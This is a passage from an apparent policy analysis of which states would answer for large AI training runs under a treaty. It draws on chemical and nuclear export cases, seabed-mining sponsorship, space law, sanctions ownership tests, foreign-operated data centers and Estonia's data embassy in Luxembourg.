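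Laws that let inspectors into plants are even less common. According to the OPCW, all of the 193 states except Somalia have a national authority, but only 118 report full powers for inspectors to enter facilities, and another 12 report partial powers. Many of the others may have no plants to inspect.

All these numbers come from governments' own reports. When a state does not answer the yearly questionnaire, the OPCW generally carries forward its earlier entry. Of the 27 states with no reported legislation, only nine replied in 2025. Some governments told the OPCW they had no full overview of their laws on the subject, and others reported weaker laws than they had the year before, partly because of poor record-keeping. A tick in the table is evidence that a state has a statute, but does not show whether anybody enforces it.

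### Imhausen-Chemie and the plant at Rabta

In the mid-1980s Imhausen-Chemie, a chemical company in Lahr, West Germany, helped Libya build a poison gas plant at Rabta, southwest of Tripoli. Libya called it a pharmaceutical factory. Ihsan Barbouti, an Iraqi businessman with offices in Europe, organized much of the construction and purchasing.

The deception relied on a fictitious second factory, a drug plant in Hong Kong called Pharma 150. A Hong Kong company with links to Imhausen posed as the customer for the plant, and Salzgitter Industriebau, an engineering firm whose parent group belonged to the West German state, drew plans for it. Suppliers then shipped equipment with papers that named destinations in East Asia, and a freight agent in Antwerp helped send it to Libya instead. Companies from several other countries also supplied the Libyan site, including Japan Steel Works, which built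 a metalworking plant next door and denied knowing of any weapons program.

West Germany had the strongest legal links, because the company was German and its managers did much of the work on German soil. Britain governed Hong Kong, and the port was in Belgium. Libya, the host state, was also the customer, so a rule that put the whole duty on the host would have been useless. In any case, no treaty yet banned such a plant, because the Chemical Weapons Convention did not exist and the 1925 Geneva Protocol bans only the use of chemical weapons.

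West German law covered part of the business, but badly. Under the Foreign Trade Act of 1961, exporters were free to sell goods abroad unless the goods were on a control list. The government added some chemical plant equipment to the list in 1984, after German firms had supplied Iraq's chemical weapons program. But ordinary pumps and pipes needed no licence, and neither did much of the advice and technical service that Germans provided abroad. An exporter who did need a licence could give a false destination. A breach was a crime only if prosecutors could show serious harm to the country's security or foreign relations, and the maximum sentence was three years.

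The government was also slow to use the powers it had. Its embassy in Moscow passed on a tip about Imhausen in 1985. The United States briefed Chancellor Helmut Kohl in November 1988, and the *New York Times* named the company on 1 January 1989. Officials in Bonn first said they had no evidence of an offence, but reversed their position within weeks. In June 1990 a court in Mannheim sentenced the head of the company, Jürgen Hippenstiel-Imhausen, to five years in prison for illegal exports and tax evasion. The tax charge accounts for part of the sentence, since the maximum for the export offence alone was less than five years.

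Parliament then changed the law. Between 1989 and 1992 West Germany, and then united Germany, required licences for certain technical services abroad, raised the penalties and introduced controls on unlisted goods that the exporter knew were for weapons in certain countries. Exporters of sensitive goods had to name a board member personally responsible for compliance. The rule for Germans who work on chemical weapons abroad also dates from this reform, in November 1990, more than two years before states signed the Chemical Weapons Convention.

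By then the plant had produced mustard gas. Libya declared about 25 tonnes of it when it joined the convention in 2004.

### Centrifuge parts from Malaysia

A. Q. Khan took centrifuge designs from the Netherlands in the 1970s and later sold the technology to other governments. One of them, Libya, wanted thousands of centrifuges. Khan's network spread the work over several countries, so that few suppliers saw more than their own part.

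His associate Buhary Syed Abu Tahir, a Sri Lankan businessman in Dubai, arranged for Scomi Precision Engineering to make some of the parts at a factory near Kuala Lumpur. The contract, from December 2001, covered 14 types of component and was worth about 13 million ringgit, then roughly $3.4 million. The nominal buyer was a company in Dubai. Urs Tinner, a Swiss engineer whom Tahir had recommended, worked at the factory as a consultant and supervised production. The Singapore subsidiary of a German metals company supplied the aluminum. Scomi sent four consignments to Dubai between December 2002 and August 2003.

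American and British intelligence services were following the last shipment. In October 2003 the German owner of the freighter *BBC China* agreed to divert the ship to Taranto in Italy, where officials unloaded containers full of centrifuge parts in Scomi's packaging. Libya announced in December that it would give up its weapons programs.

The states with a link to the Malaysian parts had very different laws, and did very different things:

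| State | Link | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | The factory's location; the company's nationality | Accepted that Scomi had not known the purpose; held Tahir without trial from 2004 to 2008; passed a general export control law in 2010 |
| United Arab Emirates | The buyer's location; the transit port | Passed an export control law in 2007 |
| Switzerland | Tinner's nationality | Prosecuted Tinner, his brother and his father; all three accepted convictions in 2012 |
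| Germany | The ship's owner; the metal supplier's parent company | Helped to stop the ship |
| Pakistan | Khan's nationality and workplace | Pardoned Khan in February 2004, kept him under house arrest and refused foreign investigators access to him |
| Libya | The final customer | Disclosed the program and handed over equipment |

The legal links in Malaysia were simple. The factory and the company were both Malaysian, and Malaysia was a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), so any version of a "jurisdiction or control" clause would have made Malaysia responsible. But the treaty's main duty to accept safeguards concerns nuclear material, and the factory had no uranium. Article III(2) barred Malaysia from providing specially designed nuclear equipment without safeguards, but it doesn't require a state to license private exporters or make unlicensed sales a crime. Malaysia had no general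 law on exports of this kind and no Additional Protocol, which would have required it to report exports of certain centrifuge parts. Judging by the evidence Malaysian police published, nobody in the government knew what the factory was making.

Controls failed for a different reason at Rabta, where the host state wanted the weapons and only the states that supplied it could have stopped the work. Malaysia had no wish to help Libya and would probably have stopped the factory if it had had a licensing law and officials able to recognize a centrifuge casing. The Malaysian case is more worrying for a treaty that relies on host states, because the parts left port four times even though the state that needed to act was obvious and willing.

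### Resolution 1540

The Khan affair pushed the United Nations Security Council to adopt resolution 1540, though the idea was slightly older. President George W. Bush had asked for a resolution against proliferation in September 2003, shortly before the seizure of the *BBC China*, and his main argument then was terrorism. In February 2004, a week after Khan confessed on Pakistani television, Bush described the network in a speech, named the Malaysian factory and repeated the request. The Council, which then included Pakistan, adopted the resolution unanimously on 28 April.

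The resolution's ban on private weapons work covers companies, because it applies to any "non-State actor", defined as an individual or entity not acting under a state's lawful authority. The third paragraph deals more directly with what had gone wrong in Malaysia and Dubai. It requires every state to account for and secure weapons-related materials, to police its borders, and to control exports, transit, trans-shipment (moving goods from one ship to another on the way), brokering and financing. States must also check who the end user is and punish violations. A committee of the Council collects reports on what each government has done, and the Council has extended the committee's mandate until 2032.

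The Security Council could bind even states outside the treaties because it used its powers under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. But the resolution requires only "appropriate" and "effective" measures, and each state decides in the first instance what those are. It does not provide for factory inspections or require governments to regulate their companies' foreign subsidiaries. The United Arab Emirates took three years to pass an export control law, and Malaysia took six.

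### Is the weakest national law decisive?

Skeptics of a "jurisdiction or control" clause can argue that it is only as effective as the weakest national law, because a company will go to the country that has it. The Khan network, for example, used Dubai as its trading center and placed orders in countries with loose controls, partly because European governments had tightened theirs. For this reason, Sims urged the parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention to close the gaps between their jurisdictions.

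The prosecutions suggest that the argument is too simple. If a project has links to six states, six governments have a chance to stop it or punish somebody, and one of them may be enough. Switzerland convicted the Tinners for work that Malaysia had no law to prevent. In 2008, a court in Stuttgart sentenced Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer who lived in Switzerland, to five and a half years for his part in the Libyan project. South African courts convicted two more engineers over equipment that the network had ordered there. The network could move its factories to places with weak laws much more easily than it could replace its experts, many of whom came from countries with strong laws.

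But all these convictions came after the event, and several of the sentences were light. Lerch's first trial collapsed in 2006. In South Africa the two men received suspended sentences. The court convicted the Tinners nine years after the ship was seized, when they had already served their time in custody. By then the Swiss government had destroyed much of the evidence, including weapons designs, and Urs Tinner had said that he worked with the CIA. One strong legal system may be enough to punish somebody, but stopping the shipment in time requires a state that has a law, knows what is happening and can act on the spot. At Scomi's factory, only Malaysia could have done that without help.

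The defendants were also nearly all individuals. An exception came in 2019, when an Antwerp court convicted three Belgian companies and two managers of exporting chemicals to Syria without a licence. The chemicals included isopropanol, an ingredient of sarin. Belgium could use its customs and export rules because the goods had left from its territory. No well-known prosecution has used the British act against a company for making chemical weapons abroad. British courts have applied it to people who made or tried to buy the poison ricin in Britain. The best-known American case under section 229 concerned a woman in Pennsylvania who put irritant chemicals on her rival's door handle and car. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that the statute did not cover such a local crime.

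A lack of prosecutions could mean that the laws deter companies or that governments do not find the offenders. The Malaysian factory is evidence for the second explanation, since intelligence work uncovered it rather than any national licensing system.

Meselson (1997), in *Strengthening the BWC and Criminalizing Biological Weapons Under International Law*, points out that national law does nothing to deter weapons work that the state has ordered or tolerates. He adds that an offender can move to a state that has no jurisdiction over the offence. He recommends the criminal law treaty proposed by the Harvard Sussex Program, which would require states to prosecute or extradite offenders, as existing treaties on hijacking and torture do. Such a rule would have made foreign travel risky for Khan, but it would not have forced Pakistan to give him up unless Pakistan had joined. It would do little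 against a company, because a company can keep its factory and all its staff in one country.

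## Can a treaty assign a company to a state directly?

The British, American and German laws on chemical weapons do not apply to a foreign subsidiary merely because of who owns it, and the treaties they implement do not require them to. But a treaty can assign a company to a particular state, wherever the company works. The 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea had to do this for deep-sea mining, because the seabed beyond national limits belongs to no state, so mining there has no host state.

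### Sponsors for seabed miners

The convention calls this seabed "the Area" and puts it under the International Seabed Authority, an organization based in Jamaica to which every party belongs. Mining companies mostly want its polymetallic nodules, lumps of rock that contain nickel, cobalt, copper and manganese. Under Article 153, in the text published by the United Nations, a private company may mine only in association with the Authority, which gives it a contract, and only if a state party sponsors it. Annex III of the convention determines which state that must be:

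- The state of the company's nationality must always sponsor it.
- A company with several nationalities, such as a consortium, needs all the states concerned.
- If another state party or its nationals "effectively control" the company, that state must sponsor it as well.

In the seabed rules, effective control means corporate control, the link that the negotiators of the Chemical Weapons Convention could not agree on. When incorporation and corporate control link a company to different states, the rules require both states to sponsor it.

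Neither nationality nor control automatically makes a state a company's sponsor, and no state has to sponsor a company. The Seabed Disputes Chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea explained why in its advisory opinion *Responsibilities and obligations of States with respect to activities in the Area* (2011). The Convention on the Law of the Sea does not treat nationality and control as enough to ensure that a company complies, so it also requires the state to make a deliberate decision to sponsor it. A company without a sponsor may not mine the seabed, whereas under the Chemical Weapons Convention a company that no state has a duty to supervise can keep operating.

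### What a sponsor owes, and when it pays

Nauru, a Pacific island state of about 12,000 people, prompted the opinion. In 2008 it sponsored an application by Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), and Tonga sponsored one by Tonga Offshore Mining Ltd. (TOML). Nauru then began to worry about what it might have to pay if something went wrong. It argued that a state that allows mining on land normally risks only what it already has, but a state that sponsors mining at sea could lose more than it owns. In 2010 Nauru proposed that the Authority ask the Chamber what sponsors were liable for.

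The convention gives a sponsor the "responsibility to ensure" that its company follows the rules. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea read this as a duty of due diligence, under which the sponsor must do its utmost. (The formula about stricter diligence for riskier activities, which the International Court of Justice endorsed in 2025, appears in this opinion.)

The Chamber was stricter about how a sponsoring state must meet its duty. The state must have laws, regulations and administrative measures that bind the company, keep them in force for as long as the company's contract runs, and update them. A private agreement between the state and the company is not enough, partly because outsiders may never see it and so can't check whether the state has met its duty. Both Nauru and Tonga fell short of that standard at first. The Authority signed its contract with Nauru's company,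 NORI, in 2011, but Nauru passed its seabed minerals law only in 2015. It signed with Tonga's company, TOML, in 2012, two years before Tonga passed its law.

Sponsors also have direct duties, such as assisting the Authority, taking precautions when the science is uncertain and giving victims of pollution a way to claim compensation.

The rules on liability are narrower. A sponsor pays only if it failed in its own duties, damage occurred, and the first caused the second. The claimant must prove the causal link. Suppose a company does $500 million of damage and can pay only $100 million of it:

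- If its sponsor had reasonable laws and enforced them, the sponsor owes nothing, and $400 million of damage goes uncompensated.
- If the sponsor had no adequate law and this caused the damage, it owes the remaining $400 million.
- If two sponsors were both at fault, the victim can claim the whole $400 million from either of them.

The Chamber recognized the gap in the first case and suggested that the Authority consider a trust fund to fill it. A sponsor that neglects its duties breaches international law even if no damage results, but in that case it owes no compensation under the convention.

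Nauru wanted a way to limit its risk and largely got one, because a state can protect itself by passing a proper law and enforcing it. This gives states a more sensible incentive than a guarantee would. For AI, requiring states to have specific kinds of law seems more useful than the rules on compensation, since the accidents that worry people most could cost more than any state can pay.

### The Metals Company

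The Chamber foresaw that companies from rich countries might set up subsidiaries in poor ones to get lighter regulation. It warned against sponsors "of convenience", like the flags of convenience used in merchant shipping. It concluded that a sponsor's general duties are the same for rich and poor states, although the duty to take precautions may vary with a state's capabilities. Equal duties remove the legal advantage of a poor sponsor, but a practical advantage remains because a tiny government has few inspectors and may badly need the money.

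The third rule in Annex III should bring in the owner's state. NORI and TOML both belong to The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, and Canada is a party to the convention, but it has never sponsored either subsidiary. The Authority must therefore read "effectively control" as something other than owning the shares, most likely as the sponsor's legal power to regulate the company. The state of incorporation nearly always has that power, so under this reading the rule would rarely require a second sponsor.

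The Authority has an awkward reason to prefer this reading. NORI and TOML applied for areas that the convention reserves for the Authority and developing states, and a private company qualifies for these only if a developing state both sponsors and effectively controls it. If ownership determined effective control, NORI and TOML would not have qualified while a Canadian company owned them.

The arrangement came under strain in April 2025, when President Donald Trump ordered American agencies to speed up permits for seabed mining in international waters. The United States is not a party to the convention and relies instead on a 1980 statute. Legal 500's *Analyzing The Legal Landscape Since Trump's 2025 Deep Sea Mining Executive Order* (2026) explains that only American citizens and companies can get a permit under this statute. The statute treats any company organized under American law as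 American, even if its owner is foreign. The Metals Company applied in April 2025 through an American subsidiary, TMC USA, for about 25,000 square kilometers of seabed. It raised this to about 65,000 in January 2026, according to The Metals Company's *NOAA Determines TMC USA's Consolidated Deep-Seabed Mining Application is in Substantial Compliance* (2026). The new area partly overlaps the areas in the Nauruan and Tongan contracts.

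| Company | State it is attached to | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The Metals Company | Canada | Owns the other three; has no sponsor |
| NORI | Nauru | Exploration contract since 2011, extended in July 2026 |
| TOML | Tonga | Exploration contract since 2012; has applied for an extension |
| TMC USA | United States | Waiting for an American mining permit |

The Authority opened an inquiry into whether its contractors were breaking their contracts. A&O Shearman's *Deep Sea Mining in 2026* (2026) attributes the inquiry largely to the parent company's move to the American route. NORI and TOML sued the Authority before the Seabed Disputes Chamber, complaining that it had singled them out without giving notice or disclosing its reasons. On 18 July 2026 the Chamber unanimously ordered the Authority to treat them fairly while the case continues and to give them the information they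 needed to respond. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *ITLOS Seabed Disputes Chamber Grants Provisional Measures in Landmark Case* (2026), this was the first time the Chamber had used its power to decide disputes rather than give advice. The Chamber has not yet ruled on whether the subsidiaries broke their contracts.

The Authority's council, meeting in Jamaica that same week, extended NORI's contract and again put off the rules for commercial mining, according to Eco-Business' *UN regulator delays deep-sea mining rules, extends disputed exploration deal*. The group therefore kept its place in the treaty system while applying to mine outside it. In November the company said it expected the American decision by mid-December, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). Conservation groups have sued over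 a related exploration application. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) alleges that the American regulator withheld information, including on whether TMC USA meets the statute's requirements.

If TMC USA starts mining, Canada, its parent company's home state, is the only state that might answer for it under the convention. The United States never joined, and Nauru and Tonga sponsor different companies. The first paragraph of Article 139 requires states to ensure compliance by companies that they or their nationals effectively control, and it doesn't mention sponsorship. But in 2011 the Chamber read the article as addressing only sponsors, on the ground that nobody can mine without one. A company mining under an American permit would undercut that reasoning. No court has had to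 decide whether Canada would then have to restrain the parent. Other states could argue that it must, and Canada would reply that the Authority has never treated share ownership as effective control.

The seabed rules therefore failed in two ways. The Authority interpreted corporate control so loosely that the parent company's state was left out, and a powerful state outside the treaty offered an alternative. Better drafting could fix the first problem but not the second.

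### "National activities" in outer space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 also governs a region without host states. During the negotiations, the Soviet Union wanted to reserve space for governments, while the United States wanted room for private companies. Their compromise, Article VI, gives states "international responsibility for national activities in outer space", including those of private companies, and requires a company to have "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party".

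Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty goes further than a sponsor's duty of diligence. Many space lawyers read it as attributing private activities to the state, so that if an American company broke the treaty, the United States would have broken it. Others see only a strict duty to supervise. The wording favors the first reading, since it makes states responsible for the activities themselves and separately responsible for ensuring that those activities comply with the treaty.

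The article doesn't define "national" or "appropriate", and governments have filled the gap with their own statutes. The American launch law, one of the more careful of these, requires a licence for any launch from American soil and for any launch by an American company anywhere. A foreign company in which Americans hold a controlling interest needs an American licence to launch from another country only if that country has agreed that the United States has jurisdiction. To launch from outside every country's territory, it needs one unless the United States has agreed that another government has jurisdiction.

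Sea Launch began launching rockets from a converted oil platform in the Pacific in 1999. Its partners were American, Russian, Ukrainian and Norwegian, the company was registered in the Cayman Islands, and the platform flew the Liberian flag, but the United States licensed the launches. Rocket Lab, an American company that launches from New Zealand, deals with regulators in both countries. In practice, then, the word "appropriate" has worked, mainly because launches are few and visible to everyone, and governments that might share the blame have a reason to talk beforehand.

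The system still depends on the launching country checking with the company's home state. The United States was clearly the appropriate state for Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, and in 2017 the American communications regulator refused permission for four of the company's very small satellites because they might be too hard to track. Swarm launched them anyway on an Indian rocket in January 2018, and later agreed to pay $900,000.

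### Tests of ownership and headquarters

American sanctions and export rules contain more precise tests. These are national laws with their own political aims, so they are useful here only as models for drafting.

A regulation on Iran, 31 CFR 560.215, has applied to foreign companies with American owners since 2012. It forbids them to knowingly do business with Iran that an American company could not do itself. An American person "owns or controls" the foreign company if at least one of three things is true:

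- The American holds at least 50% of the company, by votes or by value.
- The American holds a majority of the seats on its board.
- The American otherwise controls its actions, policies or personnel decisions.

When a foreign subsidiary breaks American sanctions on Iran, the civil penalty falls on the American parent. In 2020 Berkshire Hathaway, an investment group in Nebraska, agreed to pay about $4.1 million because a Turkish subsidiary had sold a distributor cutting tools that the subsidiary knew would go to Iran. The subsidiary was several layers down the group and had hidden the sales from its owners. Punishing the parent makes the rule easier to enforce, because the United States can collect the fine in Nebraska without sending inspectors to Turkey.

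The Biden administration's "AI diffusion rule" of January 2025 assigned companies to countries by headquarters instead. It would have required licences to export advanced AI chips to most of the world, with easier terms for companies from the United States and 18 allied countries. A company qualified for those terms only if both it and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the ownership chain, had their headquarters in one of those countries. A Chinese group therefore could not qualify by opening a subsidiary in Japan.

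The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told officials not to enforce it. It said the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries placed in a second tier. Neither objection concerned the headquarters test, which an American chip rule of October 2023 already used to cover companies with Chinese headquarters wherever they operated. The announcement left that earlier rule in place.

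### Why other governments object

In 1982, the United States applied its restrictions on supplying the Siberian gas pipeline to European subsidiaries of American companies. The European Community argued that international law lets a state regulate on the basis of territory or nationality, and that the United States had neither basis for regulating these subsidiaries.

The dispute also hurt the companies. Dresser France, a subsidiary of a Texan firm, had no option that was lawful in both countries. The French government ordered it to deliver its compressors, and when it did, the United States cut it off from American goods and technology. President Ronald Reagan lifted the restrictions that November.

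In 1996 the European Union adopted a general defense, the blocking statute, which forbids European companies to obey listed American sanctions and lets them sue for losses that the sanctions cause. The EU added the American regulations on Iran to the list in 2018. The statute has had little effect, because most large European companies left Iran anyway rather than lose the American market. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice accepted that a company might escape the penalty for breaking the statute if obeying the statute would cause disproportionate economic loss.

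The simplest reply to the European objection is that a treaty rests on consent. The Europeans objected to a power that one government had claimed for itself, but states can by treaty give one another powers that none of them could take alone. In December 1982, weeks after the pipeline dispute ended, France and the Netherlands signed the Law of the Sea convention, which includes a rule on companies that foreigners effectively control.

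When the subsidiary is in a state outside the treaty, the home state can't rely on that state's consent. It can instead regulate the parent, which is its own national, and require it to keep its subsidiaries within the rules. European governments would have little basis for calling this improper in principle, since the EU fines parent companies for cartels that their subsidiaries join. They could still object that the home state is doing indirectly what it may not do directly, and for a wholly owned subsidiary that is largely true.

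How much this matters depends on what the host state wants. A company can obey a home-state ban on certain training runs without breaking the host's law, unless the host requires the run or forbids compliance with the ban. European governments took both kinds of measure in the pipeline dispute because they wanted the pipeline. A government that had courted an AI company for its investment might do the same.

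### What each test costs, and how to avoid it

| Test | What officials must establish | Cost of applying it | Easiest way around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incorporation | An entry in a company register | Very low | Form a company somewhere else |
| Sponsorship | Whether a state has agreed to sponsor | Low at first; the sponsor then pays for supervision | Find a lenient sponsor, or work through a state outside the treaty |
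| "Appropriate" state | Whatever the governments agree it means | Low if they agree, high if they don't | Exploit their disagreement |
| Ownership of 50% or more | Who holds the shares at every level | Moderate; high where trusts or secret registers hide the owners | Sell down to 49% and keep power by contract |
| Effective corporate control | Who really makes the decisions | High, and open to dispute | Split power between several investors |
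| Headquarters of the ultimate parent | Where the top company is run from | Low for most large firms | Move, or put a new company on top |

A fixed percentage looks easy to apply, but it needs a rule for chains of companies. Suppose a parent in state A owns 60% of a holding company in state B, which owns 60% of a company in state C that trains AI models. The parent's share of the training company's value is

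0.60 × 0.60 = 0.36, or 36%

When a parent owns the training company through a chain of majority stakes, multiplying the shares can give a figure below the threshold, even though the parent can outvote everyone else at each level and so decides what the training company does. A treaty should therefore check for a majority at each step instead of multiplying the shares. It also needs a second test for actual power, like the third part of the Iran rule, or companies will keep their stakes at 49% to avoid being covered. This second test is the expensive one to apply, because officials have to read shareholder agreements and argue about what they mean.

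A headquarters is harder to fake than a registered address, but small firms can move theirs quickly. Manus, an AI company that started in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. Moving is harder for large firms with thousands of employees, though some have changed their legal home without moving many people. Medtronic, a medical device maker, became an Irish company in 2015 and kept running its business from Minneapolis.

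If an American company puts a foreign parent on top of itself, and its old shareholders end up with at least 80% of the new parent, the American tax authorities generally treat the parent as American unless the group has substantial business in the parent's country. A treaty could similarly keep a company attached to its old state for some years after it moves.

The harder tests also take more work when they must cover more companies. Thousands of chemical plants are open to international inspection, and investigating who really controls each owner would be impractical. At most a few dozen companies can afford the largest training runs, and many of them already disclose their main shareholders to stock exchanges or investors. Even a case-by-case test of corporate control would be practical for a treaty limited to those runs.

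## Which state would answer for a foreign-owned data center?

A treaty limited to the largest training runs would cover only a few dozen companies, but those companies use data centers in many countries. Often a data center is in one state and the company that runs it is from another, so the clause has to work when territory and nationality would make different governments responsible.

### How many data centers have a foreign operator

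Richardson and colleagues' dataset has the best public figures. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries, searched by hand where it found nothing clear, and checked every entry themselves. When they stopped in the third quarter of 2024, they had found 775 finished or planned projects in 123 countries, with about $360 billion of investment.

| Operator's headquarters | Projects | Investment value | AI projects | Value of AI projects |
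|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| China (including sites in China) | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| The host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Another foreign country | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| No operator identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies therefore ran three quarters of the investment with a known operator:

48 ÷ (100 − 36) = 75%

All of those projects were outside the United States, so in this sample a foreign operator is the normal case for large data centers.

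The biggest weakness is that 53% of projects have no identified operator. Some were still plans, and their backers may not have chosen an operator. The researchers suggest that they may be underestimating the American role because of this gap. That is possible, but a news report is more likely to mention Microsoft than a little-known local firm, so the American share of the unidentified projects is probably below 75%.

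The search question also included the phrase "sovereign compute projects", which favors government-backed sites over ordinary commercial ones. Investment is only a rough measure of computing capacity, Chinese projects are poorly documented, and the data predate the large Gulf deals of 2025.

The dataset classifies operators by headquarters, while the rule in *Barcelona Traction* depends on incorporation and registered office. Amazon's data centers around Dublin, for example, belong to Amazon Data Services Ireland, which the dataset would classify as American but which is Irish under *Barcelona Traction*. The United States may therefore have jurisdiction by nationality over much less than 48% of the investment.

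### Land, building, operator, chips and tenant

"Foreign-owned" can describe several parts of a data center. Richardson and colleagues counted a company as an operator if it ran the site or provided the cloud service there, and even these two jobs can belong to different companies.

In the running example, a subsidiary from state B trains a model on 10,000 rented chips in host state D, and the operator is from state A. Suppose also that a local family owns the land and an investment fund from state E owns the building:

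| Layer | Who holds it | State | How the holder could stop a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | A local family | D | End the lease, which takes months |
| Building, power and cooling | An investment fund | E | Cut the power, if the contract with the operator allows it |
| Operation | The cloud company | A | Revoke the tenant's access, within minutes |
| Chips | The cloud company | A | Switch them off or take them back |
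| Tenant | The subsidiary | B | Stop the run at once |

The owners of the land and building have the least practical power over the run, although they are usually the people meant by "the owners of a data center". The fund from state E may never have employed an engineer. A treaty that assigned data centers by ownership of the building would make state E answer for computations it cannot see. The operator has much more power, because it knows who its customers are and can deny them access.

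### The existing clauses applied to state D

Suppose a treaty banned training runs above a certain size and borrowed its clause from one of the older treaties. If D and A had both joined, the duties would be as follows:

| Model for the clause | Host state D | State A, the operator's home state |
|---|---|---|
| Test ban, 1963 | Must prohibit and prevent the run | No duty, unless A's government itself runs the place |
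| Biological Weapons Convention, Article IV | Must prohibit and prevent the run | The same duty on the broad reading, if the operator is incorporated in A |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Articles VI and VII | Must prohibit the run by criminal law, declare the site and admit inspectors | Must have criminal law for its citizens who work there and for help given from its own soil |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, Article III(1) | Must accept inspection | The same duty if A controls the activity; arguably also through the operator's nationality |
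| Additional Protocol, Article 2.a(i) | Must declare the run if it funds, specifically authorizes or controls it | The same |

The first four clauses always bind the host state, whoever owns the building or the chips. Under the last clause, a host state with no such link to a run would at most have to make a reasonable effort to report it.

State A's duties depend on the treaty's wording, but they are larger than they look because data centers can be run remotely in ways that chemical plants cannot. The operator's engineers can assign chips to a customer and restart failed machines from their desks in A, so that work takes place on A's territory. If the treaty had an assistance ban like that of the Chemical Weapons Convention, A would have to prohibit people on its soil from helping with a banned run anywhere, whether or not A "controls" the building in D.

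An operator can get around this by never asking what its customers are doing, which gives it a defense because "assist" normally implies knowing what one is helping with. It can also move the engineers to a third country.

The Additional Protocol's wording could cover A by another route. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department allowed two state-backed companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia, each to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements. If such a licence names the data center and the permitted uses, the exporting government has arguably "specifically authorized" what happens there. Under the protocol's wording, that government would then have to declare the activity but would not have to prevent it.

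### Does "control" include power over a company?

If the operator is a local subsidiary, A has no jurisdiction by nationality, so its duty depends on what "control" means. The narrow reading covers only power that a state exercises through its own officials or soldiers, while the wide reading also includes power that it exercises by giving orders to its companies.

The history of the phrase favors the narrow reading. The American government's examples for the chemical convention were all places that a state runs itself, and for the Non-Proliferation Treaty it wanted "dominant and effective control". The chemical convention also leaves companies out of the duty on nationals abroad, and its drafters would have had no reason to do that if "control" already covered every foreign plant that a state's companies run, as the wide reading holds.

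The wide reading rests on the ordinary meaning of "control". If a government can stop a computation in another country by telephoning a headquarters in its own capital, it has actual power over that computation. In 1967, when no government could switch off a foreign reactor by remote command, Adrian Fisher's test for control was the ability to dictate what happens. A would probably meet that test, since it could make sure that its cloud company's foreign subsidiary refused a banned run.

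Operators can cut off customers in another country. In July 2025 the European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft then cut Nayara off from its email and other services, even though European officials had no authority in India. It restored them within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi. These services were office software, but a cloud company can lock a customer out of rented AI chips in much the same way.

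A can have enough control to prevent a run even though D can give orders too. A's power lasts only as long as the company obeys A and D tolerates it. France told Dresser's subsidiary to ignore Washington in 1982, and D's police can enter the building. These limits would be a serious problem if A had to keep the data center running, but A's duty is to prevent a run, and stopping one is much easier than carrying one out. A large run needs electricity, working chips and valid access for its whole duration, so anyone who can withdraw one of these can end it. Several governments can have that power at the same time.

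Under the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a court would start from the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in light of the treaty's purpose, and use the negotiating record as a supplement. For the Chemical Weapons Convention, the narrow reading is clearly better, because both the text and that record support it. If an AI treaty copied the phrase without comment, lawyers would probably read it narrowly too, because they would look to the older treaties for guidance. That would be unfortunate, because the wide reading describes how data centers work much more accurately. Governments that want the wide reading will have to define the phrase that way in the treaty.

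### Estonia's server room in Luxembourg

So far D has kept its ordinary powers over the building. Some hosts have agreed to give up some of those powers to attract foreign customers. The best-known arrangement is the "data embassy", which Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* describes as a data center in one country "under the legal jurisdiction and control of another". If that were accurate, a host might hope to avoid responsibility under a "jurisdiction or control" clause by hosting one.

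Estonia and Luxembourg signed the first such agreement in June 2017. Estonia runs most of its government online and wanted a copy of its records outside the country in case of an attack. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Digital embassies get a global rulebook in WEF and Bain white paper* (2026), the copies include the registers of land, population and businesses. They are stored at Betzdorf in Luxembourg.

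Under the agreement, Luxembourg officials may not enter the room without Estonia's approval, which is presumed in a fire or similar emergency. Luxembourg may not search the room, seize the equipment or restrict communications, and Estonia may encrypt anything it chooses.

But the Luxembourg parliament's papers on the agreement contradict Reed Smith's description. Luxembourg's Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi 7185* (2017) explains that the data center is not legally an embassy and that the 1961 convention on diplomatic relations does not apply to it. A committee report in the same file places the data center on Luxembourg's territory. Luxembourg law continues to apply where international and European law leave room for it, and nobody who works there gets personal immunity. (Even a real embassy stands on the host's territory. The host's law applies inside, but its police may not go in to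 enforce it.)

Luxembourg has therefore given up much of its power to enforce the law in one room, but the room is still its territory. If Estonia used the room for a banned training run, Luxembourg would still be answerable under any of the first four clauses in the table.

Article 7 of the agreement forbids using the premises in a way that conflicts with the agreement's purpose or with other rules of international law. A banned run would conflict with both if Estonia had joined the AI treaty. Luxembourg could then ask for arbitration, but each side has two months to appoint an arbitrator. It could also end the agreement with 24 months' notice, but a tenant could finish about sixty twelve-day runs in that time.

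Luxembourg might claim that a dangerous run is an emergency and enter at once. The exception covers emergencies that "require immediate protective measures" and could endanger safety, which might include such a run, though it was plainly meant for fires. A state may also respond to another state's breach by suspending some of its own obligations. The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility do not let it violate diplomatic premises or archives in doing so, but Luxembourg itself says these premises are not diplomatic, so it would have a decent argument for cutting the power.

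### The Gulf arrangements

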